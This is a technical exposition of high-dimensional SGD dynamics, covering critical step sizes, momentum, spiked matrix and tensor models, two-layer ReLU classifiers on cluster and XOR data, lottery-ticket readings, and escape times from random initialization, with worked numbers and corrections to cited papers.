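For a single value of d, a sub-critical step size is the same as a critical one with a small c. For example, when d = 10,000, c = 0.1 gives δ = 10^(−5), which equals d^(−5/4). In the spiked models, letting c tend to zero in the critical equations recovers the sub-critical ones. Solving the critical equations with the actual value c = δd is therefore safer than deciding which regime a given experiment belongs to.

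### Trading learning rate against width

In a two-layer network, increasing the width can also reduce the noise. In *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) let the learning rate γ and the number p of hidden units both vary with d. The student's output is the average of its p units, the teacher has a fixed number of units, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and the labels have noise of variance Δ.

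Averaging over the units divides each unit's gradient by p. Once the weight vectors are scaled to have length of order one, the step size is δ = γ/(pd), so c = γ/p. In the form that Arnaboldi and colleagues use, the student-student overlaps obey

d(w_i·w_j)/dt = (gradient-flow term) + (γ/p)(noise term)

Doubling the width weakens the noise term as much as halving the learning rate does, and either change doubles the number of examples per unit of t.

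Let γ be proportional to d^(−a) and p to d^κ, and write s = a + κ. The step size is then of order d^(−1−s), and Veiga and colleagues find four regimes:

| s | Steps per unit of time | What drives the equations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | d^(1+s) | gradient flow only | "perfect learning": the noise floor tends to zero |
| 0 | d | gradient flow and noise | a plateau that depends on the learning rate and Δ |
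| between −½ and 0 | d^(1+2s) | noise only | "bad learning": overlaps with the teacher do not move |
| below −½ | none defined | no ODE guaranteed | outside the theory |

The bad-learning regime has step sizes above the critical order, which the 2022 limit theorem excludes. Veiga and colleagues obtain a limit here because they also rescale time, so that the noise term, rather than the gradient-flow term, has order one. On this time scale, the student's weights change only through noise, which dominates before the gradient can have an effect. Below s = −½, the noise can change the overlaps by more than order one in a single step, so no rescaling of time gives a limit.

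"Perfect learning" describes the noise floor, which SGD may not reach. If the student starts with no overlap with the teacher, its hidden units never specialize under these equations, whatever the step size. The evidence for the vanishing floor is a scaling argument and simulations with eight student units and four teacher units. For κ = 0 and a = ½, the final error should fall as d^(−0.5), and the fitted exponents are −0.458, −0.494 and −0.497 at three noise levels. For a = ¼, the predicted exponent is −0.25, and the fitted values of −0.201, −0.295 and −0.201 match it less closely.

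Veiga and colleagues advise staying in the perfect-learning regime but close to the plateau line, because a larger s needs more data. At d = 1,000 and fixed width, raising a from 0 to ½ divides both the learning rate and the predicted floor by 32, but each unit of time then takes 32 times as many examples.

These analyses also give a convergence rate, which the general theorem does not. Arnaboldi and colleagues bound the largest error in any overlap by e^(Ct)√δ, provided that the weights and γ/p stay bounded. At d = 10,000 and c = 1, √δ is 0.01, but the exponential factor can make the bound useless at large t. The original version by Veiga and colleagues has an extra factor of log p. Their proof also fills gaps in the 2019 proof by Goldt and colleagues, in particular by showing that the squared lengths of the student's weight vectors do not grow too fast.

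The bound holds at finite d, so it applies whether γ/(pd) is small because of a small learning rate, a high dimension or a large width. Arnaboldi and colleagues use this to treat all three limits with one set of equations. When γ/p is also small, the equations no longer depend on the dimension, and networks with different d follow the same curve if their overlaps start at the same values. The dimension then affects the curve only through the size of the overlaps at a random start.

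Width is a less complete remedy when it grows in proportion to d and the step size stays critical. All hidden units are updated using the same example and the same prediction error, so their noise is correlated. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, follow the parts of the weight vectors orthogonal to the teacher's directions over a number of steps proportional to d. These parts start out nearly orthogonal to one another, but the shared noise gives them common directions, so tracking only their lengths is not enough. In simulations with d = p = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue of their matrix of inner products rises from about 4 to about 63 after 2,000 steps. Freezing the directions of the orthogonal parts lowers the test error in simulations, which suggests that this alignment is harmful. The simulations use the ReLU, which the proofs do not cover.

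### What momentum changes

With momentum, the weights move along a running average b of past gradients:

b⁺ = βb + (1 − β)∇L

w⁺ = w − δb⁺

A gradient stays in the average for about 1/(1 − β) steps, which is ten steps for β = 0.9. Everett and Paquette (2026) analyse this update in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* for linear regression with batches of B examples. Each input is nonzero with probability ρ. This models the embedding layer of a language model, where a token's weights receive a gradient only if the token occurs in the batch. The closed list consists of the squared length of b, the inner product of b with w − v, and R.

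The behaviour depends on the ratio

ω² = δρ/(1 − β)

which compares the memory of the average with 1/(δρ), the number of steps that SGD needs to reduce the error by a constant factor. For B = 1, ρ = 1, δ = c/d and a fixed β, this ratio tends to zero, and R obeys the same equation as without momentum. With d = 10,000, c = 1 and β = 0.9, ω² is only 0.001. To change the limit, the memory has to grow with d, for example with β = 1 − 1/d.

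Some versions of momentum omit the factor 1 − β in front of the gradient. The limit is then that of SGD with learning rate δ/(1 − β), so β = 0.9 multiplies c by ten. A run with c = 0.3 would behave like one with c = 3 and diverge.

When ω² is of order one, the error behaves like a damped spring. If the noise is negligible, R = x², where

x″ + x′ + ω²x = 0

and one unit of time is 1/(1 − β) steps. Below ω² = ¼ the error decays without oscillating, and above it the error oscillates. At ω² = ¼, R decays at a rate of about 1 − β per step, apart from a slowly varying factor, while SGD with the same learning rate decays at 2δρ = (1 − β)/2. This is the twofold speed-up that Everett and Paquette find when both methods have the same noise floor. If one may tune the learning rate freely, momentum has no such advantage. When ω² is very large, the error oscillates many times within the memory of the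 average and decays no faster than that memory.

Unlike Theorem 2.3, their comparison with the spring equation covers all steps at once, with an error of order 1 − β. It requires a learning rate safely below the stability limit δ_max, which satisfies

1/δ_max = (d + 2 − ρ)/(2B) + (ρ/2)(1 − β)/(1 + β)

The first term comes from the gradient noise and does not contain β. It dominates for small batches, and for B = 1 it reduces to the earlier condition c < 2. Momentum raises only the limit set by the second term, which comes from the curvature of the loss. With d = B = 10,000 and ρ = 1, δ_max is about 1 without momentum and 1.9 with β = 0.9.

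Momentum helps more when many tokens share one learning rate. The most frequent token then limits the learning rate, and the rarest token determines how long training takes. Everett and Paquette calculate the critical batch size, beyond which doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps. It is about 4d/ρ_max for SGD and 4d/√(ρ_max ρ_min) for well-tuned momentum, where ρ_max and ρ_min are the highest and lowest token frequencies. If the highest frequency is 10,000 times the lowest, momentum raises the critical batch size by a factor of 100. In an experiment with a model that predicts each token from the previous one, momentum helped slightly at small batch sizes and much more at large ones.

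*Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about memory for a linear model in which the variances of the input coordinates follow a power law. With a fixed β, the loss falls with the same exponents as under SGD. The exponents improve over a broad range of power laws if the memory grows in proportion to the number of steps taken and the learning rate for the averaged gradient follows a suitable schedule. In one version, this learning rate is smaller than the ordinary one by a factor of order d, and the method behaves like SGD for about d steps before it improves on it. Experiments with language models built on LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, also showed better exponents than SGD.

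## Solving the equations: a hidden direction and a two-layer classifier

A numerical solution of a closed system covers only one starting point and one set of constants. Fixed points are more informative because every solution in the examples below settles at one of them. The long-run behaviour therefore depends on where the fixed points lie, which of them are stable, and which starting points lead to each.

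### A hidden direction in a noisy matrix

In the spiked matrix model, each example is a d × d matrix Y = λvvᵀ + Z, where λ > 0 is the signal strength and the entries of Z are independent standard Gaussians. SGD runs on the loss ‖Y − wwᵀ‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The two statistics are the overlap m and r² = ‖w‖² − m², the squared length of the part of w orthogonal to v. Multiplying out the square and averaging over Z gives the population loss

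Φ = −2λm² + (m² + r²)² + constant

The population drift comes from the gradient of Φ. For the overlap it is 4λm − 4(m² + r²)m, and there is no corrector, because m is linear in w. For r² the population drift is −8(m² + r²)r². The corrector comes from the term −2wᵀZw in the loss. The gradient of this term is −2(Z + Zᵀ)w, which has variance close to 8(m² + r²) along each direction. Summing over the d − 1 directions orthogonal to v and multiplying by δ = c/d leaves 8c(m² + r²). Together these give the equations in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*:

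dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²)

dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c)

Under the second equation, r² moves towards c whatever the overlap is, except at the unstable fixed point w = 0. When r² = c, the first equation has a fixed point at m = 0 and, only if the signal strength λ exceeds c, two more where m² = λ − c.

Near m = 0 a small overlap changes at rate 4(λ − c). If λ < c it decays, and SGD ends with no information about v. If λ > c it grows, and the stable fixed points are m = ±√(λ − c). Both signs are equally good, since w and −w give the same matrix wwᵀ. At these points the squared cosine of the angle between w and v is

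m²/(m² + r²) = 1 − c/λ

A solution that starts with r² = c keeps that value, and m² then follows an S-shaped curve:

m² = (λ − c)/(1 + A e^(−8(λ − c)t)), where A = (λ − c)/m₀² − 1

and m₀ is the starting overlap. Take λ = 1.2, c = 1 and m₀ = 0.1. The final value of m² is 0.2, and the solution gets halfway there at t = 1.84, or 2,760 steps if d = 1,500. For a random start, where m₀ tends to zero, one also needs the fluctuations, which determine how long SGD takes to escape.

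### The price of a large step

For gradient flow, the squared cosine would be 1 for any λ > 0, but at the critical step size it depends strongly on c. The table uses λ = 1.2. Its fourth column compares the population loss at the stable fixed point with the loss at w = 0. The last column gives the number of examples needed for a small overlap to grow tenfold once r² has reached c.

| c | Overlap m | Squared cosine | Loss minus loss at w = 0 | Examples for tenfold growth |
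|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1/6 | +0.96 | 2.9d |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.6d |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.92 | −1.20 | 5.2d |

With c = 1, gradient noise makes up five-sixths of the squared length of w. The population loss is then higher than for the zero vector, so anyone who watched only the loss would conclude that training had failed, even though w contains part of the signal.

Per example, a small overlap grows at rate 4c(λ − c)/d, which is largest at c = λ/2. As in linear regression, a larger c than this makes SGD both slower and less accurate. Below λ/2, reducing c makes SGD slower but more accurate. Reducing c from 0.6 to 0.1, for example, requires about three times as many examples but raises the squared cosine from 0.50 to 0.92. Training with c = 0.6 until the overlap has grown and then switching to c = 0.1 gives most of the speed of the larger c and most of the accuracy of the smaller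 one. The limit theorem applies to each stage separately.

Adding a ridge penalty (α/2)‖w‖² shortens w but doesn't improve its alignment with the hidden direction. The penalty subtracts αm from the first equation and 2αr² from the second. Solving again gives ‖w‖² = λ − α/4 with the same squared cosine, 1 − c/λ.

One can extract more information from the data than SGD does at a constant step size. One way is to average N examples, symmetrize the result and take its leading eigenvector. By a standard formula from random matrix theory, the squared cosine between this eigenvector and v is 1 − d/(2Nλ²) when that is positive. For λ = 1.2, the squared cosine is 0.65 with N = d examples and 0.97 with N = 10d. SGD with c = 1 stays at 1/6 however many examples it processes.

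The same theory has a sharp transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, below which the leading eigenvector has no overlap with the signal. The 2022 paper sets c = 1 in most of its analysis and calls the change at λ = 1 a dynamical analogue of that transition. The analogy is good, but the value 1 comes from the choice of step size. In general the threshold is λ = c, so halving the learning rate lets SGD pick up a signal half as strong.

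### Tensors of order three, and a barrier for warm starts

Now let each example be a three-dimensional array with entries λv_iv_jv_k plus standard Gaussian noise, and let SGD fit it by the array with entries w_iw_jw_k. The population loss becomes −2λm³ + (m² + r²)³ plus a constant, and the same steps as before lead to

dm/dt = 6m(λm − (m² + r²)²)

dr²/dt = −12(m² + r²)²(r² − c)

Again r² tends to c. The signal term, which was proportional to m for matrices, is now proportional to m². When m is small, the signal term is therefore weaker than the term that shrinks the overlap, so m = 0 is stable for every λ and every c > 0.

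For c = 1, a fixed point with non-zero overlap must satisfy

λ = (1 + m²)²/m

The right-hand side is large when m is very small or very large. Its derivative is zero when 3m² = 1, so its minimum is 16√3/9 ≈ 3.08, at m = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. If λ is below this minimum, SGD loses any overlap it starts with.

At λ = 4, the equation 4m = (1 + m²)² has two positive solutions, m = 1 and m ≈ 0.296. A positive overlap grows between these values and shrinks outside them, so m = 1 is stable, with a squared cosine of 1/2, and m ≈ 0.296 is unstable. With r² = 1 at the start, a run with an initial overlap of 0.35 ends near 1, while one with an initial overlap of 0.25 ends near 0. At d = 10,000, a random start has an overlap of about 0.01, far below 0.296. Over longer times, a random start can succeed only if the signal strength grows with d.

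An overlap of 0.25 is a warm start, meaning one that already contains information about v, and under gradient flow it would be good enough. With c = 0 the two equations give

d(m/r)/dt = 6λm · (m/r)

so the ratio of signal to noise in w increases from any positive overlap. The barrier is entirely an effect of the corrector. For starts with r² = c, halving c to 0.5 lowers the barrier at λ = 4 from 0.296 to 0.064 and raises the final squared cosine from 0.50 to 0.78. In the other direction, the threshold for λ is 3.08c^(3/2), so at λ = 4 the informative fixed point disappears once c exceeds about 1.19.

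The 2022 paper lists the non-zero fixed points in pairs ±m for tensors of every order, but they come in such pairs only for even orders. For order three, changing the sign of w changes the sign of the whole array, so a negative overlap is of no use, and the equations drive it back to zero. *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (2024) treats tensors with several hidden directions but leaves critical step sizes to future work. It is therefore unknown how such barriers would interact when there is more than one direction to find.

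### Two clusters and two ReLU units

In the spiked models, the constant c determines how well SGD does. The classifiers in the same paper can fail for a different reason, related to the signs of the starting weights.

In the two-cluster problem, the cluster centred at μ has label 1 and the one centred at −μ has label 0. Both are equally likely, μ has length one, and the noise has variance 1/λ in each coordinate. (So λ again measures the strength of the signal, but on a different scale.) A network with two ReLU units assigns label 1 the probability

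S(a₁ max(w₁·x, 0) + a₂ max(w₂·x, 0)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label) plus a ridge penalty of strength α on all the weights. SGD trains both layers. A network without a hidden layer would be enough for this task, but the authors use two layers to prepare for a task that needs them.

The seven statistics counted earlier include the overlaps m₁ = w₁·μ and m₂ = w₂·μ. The right-hand sides of their equations are Gaussian averages with no closed form. The corrector appears only in the equations for the three inner products among the parts of w₁ and w₂ orthogonal to μ, where it equals (c/λ)a_ia_j times an average between 0 and 1.

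To obtain explicit formulas, the 2022 paper takes a second limit. It first sends d to infinity with λ fixed, then sends λ to infinity, so that the cluster noise vanishes. The equations from the first limit describe data in which noise dominates each input, since the noise has squared length of about d/λ and the centre has length one. The vanishing-noise system approximates these equations when λ is large but fixed. It does not determine how much noise the classifier tolerates, and when λ is too small, no fixed point classifies well.

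In the second limit, the corrector vanishes and c drops out of the equations. The failures described below are therefore failures of gradient flow, so reducing the learning rate does not prevent them.

What remains is simple, because each cluster now acts like a single point. A unit with m_i > 0 is active only on the cluster at μ, and one with m_i < 0 only on the cluster at −μ. The orthogonal parts decay to zero because of the penalty. As long as m₁ and m₂ have the same sign, the other statistics obey

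dm_i/dt = ½ a_i S(−a₁m₁ − a₂m₂) − αm_i

da_i/dt = ½ m_i S(−a₁m₁ − a₂m₂) − αa_i

If m₁ and m₂ have opposite signs, each unit has a cluster to itself, and −a_im_i replaces the sum inside S.

Unit i turns towards μ if a_i starts positive and towards −μ if it starts negative. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that the sum a_i + m_i changes at the relative rate ½S − α, and the difference a_i − m_i at the relative rate −½S − α. Neither can change sign, and the difference always shrinks relative to the sum. At a random start m_i is close to zero, so both are close to a_i and share its sign. From then on a_i keeps its sign and m_i takes the same one.

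The starting values of a₁ and a₂ are independent standard Gaussians. With probability 1/2 they have opposite signs, and the network ends up with one unit for each cluster. Otherwise they have the same sign, and both units turn towards the same cluster.

For α < ¼ the fixed points are explicit. They all have m_i = a_i, and with C = ln((1 − 2α)/(2α)) they are:

- the zero network, which is unstable;
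- two stable points with one unit per cluster, where (a₁, a₂) is (√C, −√C) or (−√C, √C);
- two quarter-circles a₁² + a₂² = C on which a₁ and a₂ have the same sign.

For α > ¼ the penalty is so strong that every solution shrinks to the zero network. At α = 0.1, C is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A good classifier assigns probability 0.8 to the correct label on both clusters, and its loss, including the penalty, is 0.50. On a quarter-circle, the network assigns probability 0.8 to the correct label on one cluster and exactly ½ on the other, where no unit is active. The loss on the quarter-circle is 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the zero network, so the training curve drops and then flattens as if the run had converged.

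The quarter-circles count as unstable only because of their end points. If a₂ = 0, a small push that makes a₂ and m₂ negative grows, and the second unit then moves to the neglected cluster. Under the equations, a solution in the interior of the arc stays there, and SGD's motion after it arrives there has to be studied over longer times.

"Bad" is a little harsh for this classifier. The paper counts half of the data as misclassified, but the outputs are 0.8 on one cluster and 0.5 on the other, so moving the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 would separate the clusters perfectly. The network has no output bias that could learn this shift. The paper leaves out biases because the best decision boundary passes through the origin, but a bias could still make a difference to training.

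The simulations use d = 500 and α = 0.1, at several values of λ. They consist of 500 runs of 100d = 50,000 steps each, starting from random Gaussian weights. The fraction of runs in which m₁ and m₂ end with opposite signs agrees with the predicted half. With 500 runs, chance would move this fraction by about 0.02. The end points of the runs approach the predicted fixed points as λ increases.

### Four clusters: the XOR problem

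In the XOR problem, the clusters at μ and −μ have label 1 and those at ν and −ν have label 0. The network now needs a trained hidden layer. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, found that a small trained network gets close to the best possible error with a number of examples proportional to d. If the first layer is random and fixed, the number has to grow like d².

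The classifier needs at least four units, one for each centre. With vanishing noise, if a_i starts positive, the unit's overlap with ν decays and its overlap with μ grows away from zero, keeping its initial sign. If a_i starts negative, the roles of μ and ν are swapped. The initial sign of a_i therefore determines the label of the centre where the unit ends up, and the initial sign of w_i·μ (or of w_i·ν, if a_i is negative) determines which of the two centres with that label it is. With random Gaussian initial weights, each unit is equally likely to end up at any of the four centres, independently of the other units.

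The chance of success with four units is then the chance that four independent draws from four centres are all different:

4!/4⁴ = 24/256 = 3/32

The paper derives the same number another way. Two of the four output weights must be positive and two negative, which has probability 3/8. Each pair must then solve its own two-cluster problem, which has probability 1/2 for each pair.

The other 29/32 of the runs end with at least one centre uncovered. Three of the four centres are covered in 56% of all runs, two in 33% and just one in 2%.

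The fixed points have the same structure. For α < 1/8 and four units, the 2022 paper counts 39 connected sets of fixed points. The 24 stable sets correspond to the ways of assigning one unit to each of the four centres. The other 15 correspond to the ways of covering fewer than four centres: one way to cover none, four to cover one, six to cover two and four to cover three. At each covered centre, the squared output weights of the units there sum to ln((1 − 4α)/(4α)). (The paper prints this as logit(−4α), which is undefined. It should be −logit(4α).) At α = 0.1 the sum is about 0.41, and the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.6 at covered centres and 0.5 at uncovered ones.

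As with two clusters, many of these runs would classify correctly with a different threshold. If all the uncovered centres have the same label, their output is 0.5 and the output at both centres with the other label is 0.6 or 0.4, so a threshold between the two values separates the labels. Counting the assignments, this or full coverage happens in 196 of 256 cases, or 77%, compared with the 9% that succeed when the threshold is fixed at 0.5.

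The argument for 3/32 also has a gap. With zero noise, the rate of change of an overlap jumps when the overlap crosses zero. If a_i is positive, w_i·μ initially rises at rate a_i/8 when it is slightly positive and falls at the same rate when it is slightly negative. The starting overlaps are of order 1/√d and vanish in the limit, so the paper treats each one as an infinitesimal positive or negative number. But at any fixed positive noise level, there is no jump. A unit with zero overlap responds equally to the clusters at μ and −μ, so their effects on w_i·μ cancel, and the limiting ODE stays at zero overlap over any fixed time. The time needed to leave zero overlap grows like log d, which is beyond the ballistic limit. Symmetry still makes both signs equally likely for a single unit, but it does not make the units independent, since they all see the same examples.

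Refinetti and colleagues avoid the difficulty by starting their equations from non-zero overlaps. The difficulty does not arise in the two-cluster problem, because an overlap of zero there changes at rate a_i/4 at every noise level.

For XOR data with positive noise, the evidence for 3/32 is therefore mainly numerical. The simulations have the same design as for two clusters. A run succeeds if it ends with two positive and two negative output weights and the overlaps have the right signs. The theory predicts about 47 successes in 500 runs, give or take six or seven, and the reported fractions agree with this.

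In practice the cluster centres are unknown, so it would be useful to have another way to recognize a bad run. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* gives one for this network, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the test loss with respect to the output weights. Four eigenvalues, one for each cluster, stand clearly apart from the rest when SGD reaches a good classifier, and fewer do when it reaches a bad one. For wide networks the separation appears only during training. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) lists the exact noise levels and times at which these eigenvalues separate as an open question.

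### What more units do

With K units, the network succeeds at vanishing noise if at least one unit goes to each centre. The 2022 paper gives the probability as

2^(−K) Σ (K choose k)(1 − 2^(1−k))(1 − 2^(1+k−K)), summed over k from 2 to K − 2

where k is the number of positive output weights. Since each unit is an independent draw from four centres, this is the coupon-collector problem, and the sum equals

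1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K

| Units K | Probability that all four centres have a unit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.96 |
| 21 | 0.99 |

For large K, each additional unit multiplies the chance of failure by about ¾.

Adding units is much more efficient than starting again. A single network needs 21 units to reach 99%, whereas retraining a four-unit network would take 47 independent runs, or 188 trained units in total. The single network needs fewer because any four suitable units will do, and its 21 units contain 5,985 groups of four.

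If we can choose the initial weights, success need not depend on luck. We can set w₂ = −w₁ with both output weights positive, and w₄ = −w₃ with both output weights negative. The overlaps within each pair then have opposite signs, so in the zero-noise equations four units always cover the four centres.

Refinetti and colleagues had already seen the effect of width in simulations. They trained on the squared error instead of the cross-entropy, without a penalty, at d = 800 and noise variance 0.1, with 20 runs for each width. Wider networks reached the optimal solution more often, but the runs that reached it were equally accurate at every width. Their remaining error comes from points that the noise moves into a neighbouring cluster's region. Even a classifier built from the true centres gets about 2.5% of the points wrong at this noise level. Twenty runs are too few to test the formula closely,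 since a true probability of 0.62 could easily produce an observed success rate anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75.

### Is this a lottery-ticket effect?

The 2022 paper presents the XOR result as a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that generalizes about as well as the full network when trained from scratch. In the 2022 paper's interpretation, a wide network succeeds because it contains more tickets.

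In the zero-noise equations, this reading passes a stricter test than the one in the paper. The test, which follows from the hypothesis itself, is to remove the rest of the network and train the subnetwork alone. If a wide network contains four units whose starting signs point to the four centres, those four still reach a good classifier when trained alone from the same starting weights, because the signs that decide where a unit goes do not depend on the other units. A network without such a group fails at any width, so in this model a winning ticket at the start is both necessary and sufficient for reaching a good classifier.

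With noise, the outcome no longer depends only on the initialization. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) solve the equations for the same clusters with positive noise and a trainable bias in each hidden unit. The bias also lets SGD switch a unit off. In agreement with the lottery picture, wider networks have a lower average error over random initializations, until the clusters overlap so much that no network does well.

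The result also depends on the order of the examples, even from the same starting weights. They compare random order with a curriculum that makes early examples easier by starting the centres three times as far from the origin and gradually moving them in. With four units and a noise standard deviation of 0.4, the curriculum leads to more covered centres. At 0.1 it leads to slightly fewer. Their explanation is that a little noise helps the network escape a bad start, and the curriculum removes that noise. Since these are solutions of an ODE, which has no random kicks, the noise must help by changing the average drift. In a separate experiment at a standard deviation of 1, three units start at their centres and the fourth starts at an angle to the remaining centre. The curriculum brings the fourth unit to its centre from a wider range of angles than random order does.

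Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also find that the benefit of a curriculum disappears when the network is wide enough to cover all the centres without one. In experiments with fully connected networks on images of clothing, the benefit grew with width up to about 100 units per layer, then shrank. This pattern fits the account, but width also changes many other things, and they did not count tickets in these experiments.

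Experiments on deep networks support one part of the XOR picture and contradict another. In the XOR model, the signs of the starting weights matter but their sizes do not. Oh and colleagues find something similar across various architectures and datasets. They copy the pattern of remaining weights and their signs from a trained sparse network to a randomly initialized one. Training can then reach a solution connected to the original by a path of low error. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) compares signs and sizes directly in a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 90% of its weights removed. Starting from learned signs and random sizes works well, while starting from learned sizes and random signs is barely better than a random sparse start.

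The contradiction concerns where the good signs come from. In the XOR model at zero noise, no output weight ever changes sign, so width can help only if the right combination of signs is present at the start. In the ResNet50 experiments, some methods start with the full network and remove weights later. These methods settle on useful signs early in training, while networks that are sparse from the beginning do not find stable signs and perform worse. The extra weights there thus help largely by letting SGD correct the signs.

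## Starting from random weights: fluctuations and the time to escape

When the weights start as random Gaussians of variance 1/d, the overlap m = w·v is initially of order 1/√d. The ballistic limit replaces this value with zero, and in the spiked models and phase retrieval the ODE then keeps the overlap at zero forever. SGD itself often moves away from zero. In simulations of the spiked matrix model in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, with d = 1,500 and signal strength λ = 1.2, it does so within 15,000 steps. To find out under what conditions this happens and how long it takes, we have to study the overlap at scale 1/√d.

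### Magnifying the overlap

Let m̃ = √d·m, which is of order one at a random start. In the spiked matrix model, the ballistic equation for m is dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²), where r² is the squared length of the part of w orthogonal to v. Multiplying it by √d gives m̃ a drift of 4m̃(λ − r² − m̃²/d), and the m̃²/d term vanishes as d grows.

The noise no longer vanishes. One step adds −δ ξ·v to m, with variance 8r²δ², so it adds 8r²δ²d to the variance of m̃. One unit of t contains 1/δ steps, which together contribute 8r²δd = 8cr². The limit is therefore

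dm̃ = 4(λ − r²)m̃ dt + √(8cr²) dB

while r² follows the same ODE as before and tends to c. Once it is there,

dm̃ = 4(λ − c)m̃ dt + 2√2 c dB

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which means its drift is linear and its noise is constant. When c = 1, it is the limit in the 2022 paper, with drift 4(λ − 1)m̃ and noise 2√2.

If λ < c, the drift pulls m̃ back towards zero, and it settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance c²/(c − λ). For λ = 0.8 and c = 1 the variance is 5, so at d = 1,500 the overlap fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.058 and never becomes large enough to be useful.

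If λ > c, the drift pushes m̃ away from zero. The solution is e^(4(λ − c)t) times the sum of m̃(0) and a random term whose variance approaches c²/(λ − c). The random term comes mostly from the earliest steps, because later noise has less time to grow. For λ = 1.2 and c = 1, the random term has variance 5 and m̃(0) has variance 1, so the examples SGD sees early on matter more than the initial weights. The overlap ends with its initial sign in only about 63% of these runs. The noise also lets a run that starts at exactly zero overlap escape.

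The 2022 paper also gives a limit in which both m and r² − 1 are multiplied by √d, but the printed equations contain two errors. For matrices, the drift of m̃ appears as 4(λm̃ − 1), which would favour one sign of the overlap even though the problem is symmetric in sign. The proof drops a factor of m̃, and the correct drift is 4(λ − 1)m̃. The noise in √d(r² − 1) should be 8 dB rather than 2√2 dB. One step changes r² by about −2δ ξ·w, and ξ·w has variance 16 when w has length one, so the variance of √d(r² − 1) grows by 4 · 16 · δd = 64 per unit of t from the noise. At d = 2,000 and c = 1, r² should fluctuate around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.045.

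Fluctuations are also more sensitive to the data than the ballistic limit is. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the fluctuations can depend on more than the mean and variance of the inputs.

### From a growth rate to a number of steps

An overlap of order one corresponds to m̃ of order √d. Growth at rate 4(λ − c) takes m̃ from order one to order √d in time ½ log d / (4(λ − c)), where log is the natural logarithm. One unit of t is d/c steps, so the escape takes about

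d log d / (8c(λ − c)) steps

At λ = 1.2 this is 0.63 d log d for c = 1, 0.35 d log d for c = 0.6 and 1.14 d log d for c = 0.1. Escape is again fastest at c = λ/2.

At realistic dimensions the formula is rough, because log d is not much larger than the terms it leaves out. A better estimate feeds the random starting point into the S-shaped solution of the ballistic equation. For λ = 1.2 and c = 1, the effective starting value of m̃ is a Gaussian variable with variance 1 + 5 = 6. If G is a standard Gaussian variable, m² reaches half its final value at

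t = log(0.2d/(6G²)) / 1.6

For d = 1,500, the median escape time is about 4,400 steps, and 90% of runs should escape between 2,400 and 8,900 steps. The leading formula gives 6,900. The width of the 90% range stays at about 4.3 units of t however large d is, so the delay still varies randomly from run to run. Two runs with the same settings may have very different training curves only because they escaped at different times.

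These counts are heuristic, since nobody has rigorously joined the diffusive and ballistic limits in this setting. The diffusive limit holds over a fixed interval of t, while the escape takes a time that grows like log d. The ballistic limit applies only once the overlap is of order one. Neither limit covers overlaps such as d^(−1/4), which tend to infinity on the diffusive scale and to zero on the ballistic scale as d grows. The 2022 paper suggests that one could show escape in order d log d steps by combining limits at a sequence of intermediate scales, but it does not carry this out.

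### Tensors: a pull that noise can sometimes beat

For the spiked tensor of order three with fixed λ, the signal term is proportional to m² and disappears after magnification. Once r² = c, what remains is

dm̃ = −6c²m̃ dt + 2√3 c^(3/2) dB

The overlap m̃ is always pulled back toward zero, and its distribution settles to a Gaussian with variance c. A random vector of squared length c has the same distribution of m̃, so SGD ends up no better aligned with the hidden direction than a random vector of that length.

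The signal survives magnification if it grows with the dimension as λ = Λ√d. For c = 1 and r² = 1, multiplying the ballistic equation by √d gives

dm̃ = 6m̃(Λm̃ − 1) dt + 2√3 dB

The 2022 paper prints the factor in brackets as Λ − 1, which would give a sharp transition at Λ = 1, as for matrices. The paper's own proof contains the extra power of m̃, which removes the transition. For every Λ > 0, the drift pulls m̃ toward zero while m̃ is below 1/Λ. Random fluctuations eventually carry m̃ past this point, and the drift then takes it to infinity in finite time. SGD therefore leaves the scale 1/√d for every Λ > 0, in a number of steps proportional to d. The expected time contains a factor of about e^(1/(6Λ²)), which is 1.2 for Λ = 1 and 65 for Λ = 0.2, so escape takes long when the signal is weak.

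### Single-index models and the information exponent

The difference between matrices and tensors of order three has a counterpart in regression. A single-index model is the teacher-student problem with one hidden vector v, where y = f(v·x) + ε. One integer computed from f mostly determines whether SGD can find v from a random start.

To compute it, expand f in Hermite polynomials, f(z) = a₀ + a₁h₁(z) + a₂h₂(z) + … The first few are h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6. For two standard Gaussian variables with correlation m, the average of h_j of one times h_k of the other is m^k if j = k and zero otherwise. If w has length one, the population loss is therefore

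Φ = constant − (a₁²m + a₂²m² + a₃²m³ + …)

The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 with a_k ≠ 0. Near m = 0, the loss drives the overlap m upwards at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). If the exponent is 1, this rate is nonzero even at m = 0, so the ODE's solution leaves zero by itself and there is no escape problem. If the exponent is 2 or more, zero is a fixed point.

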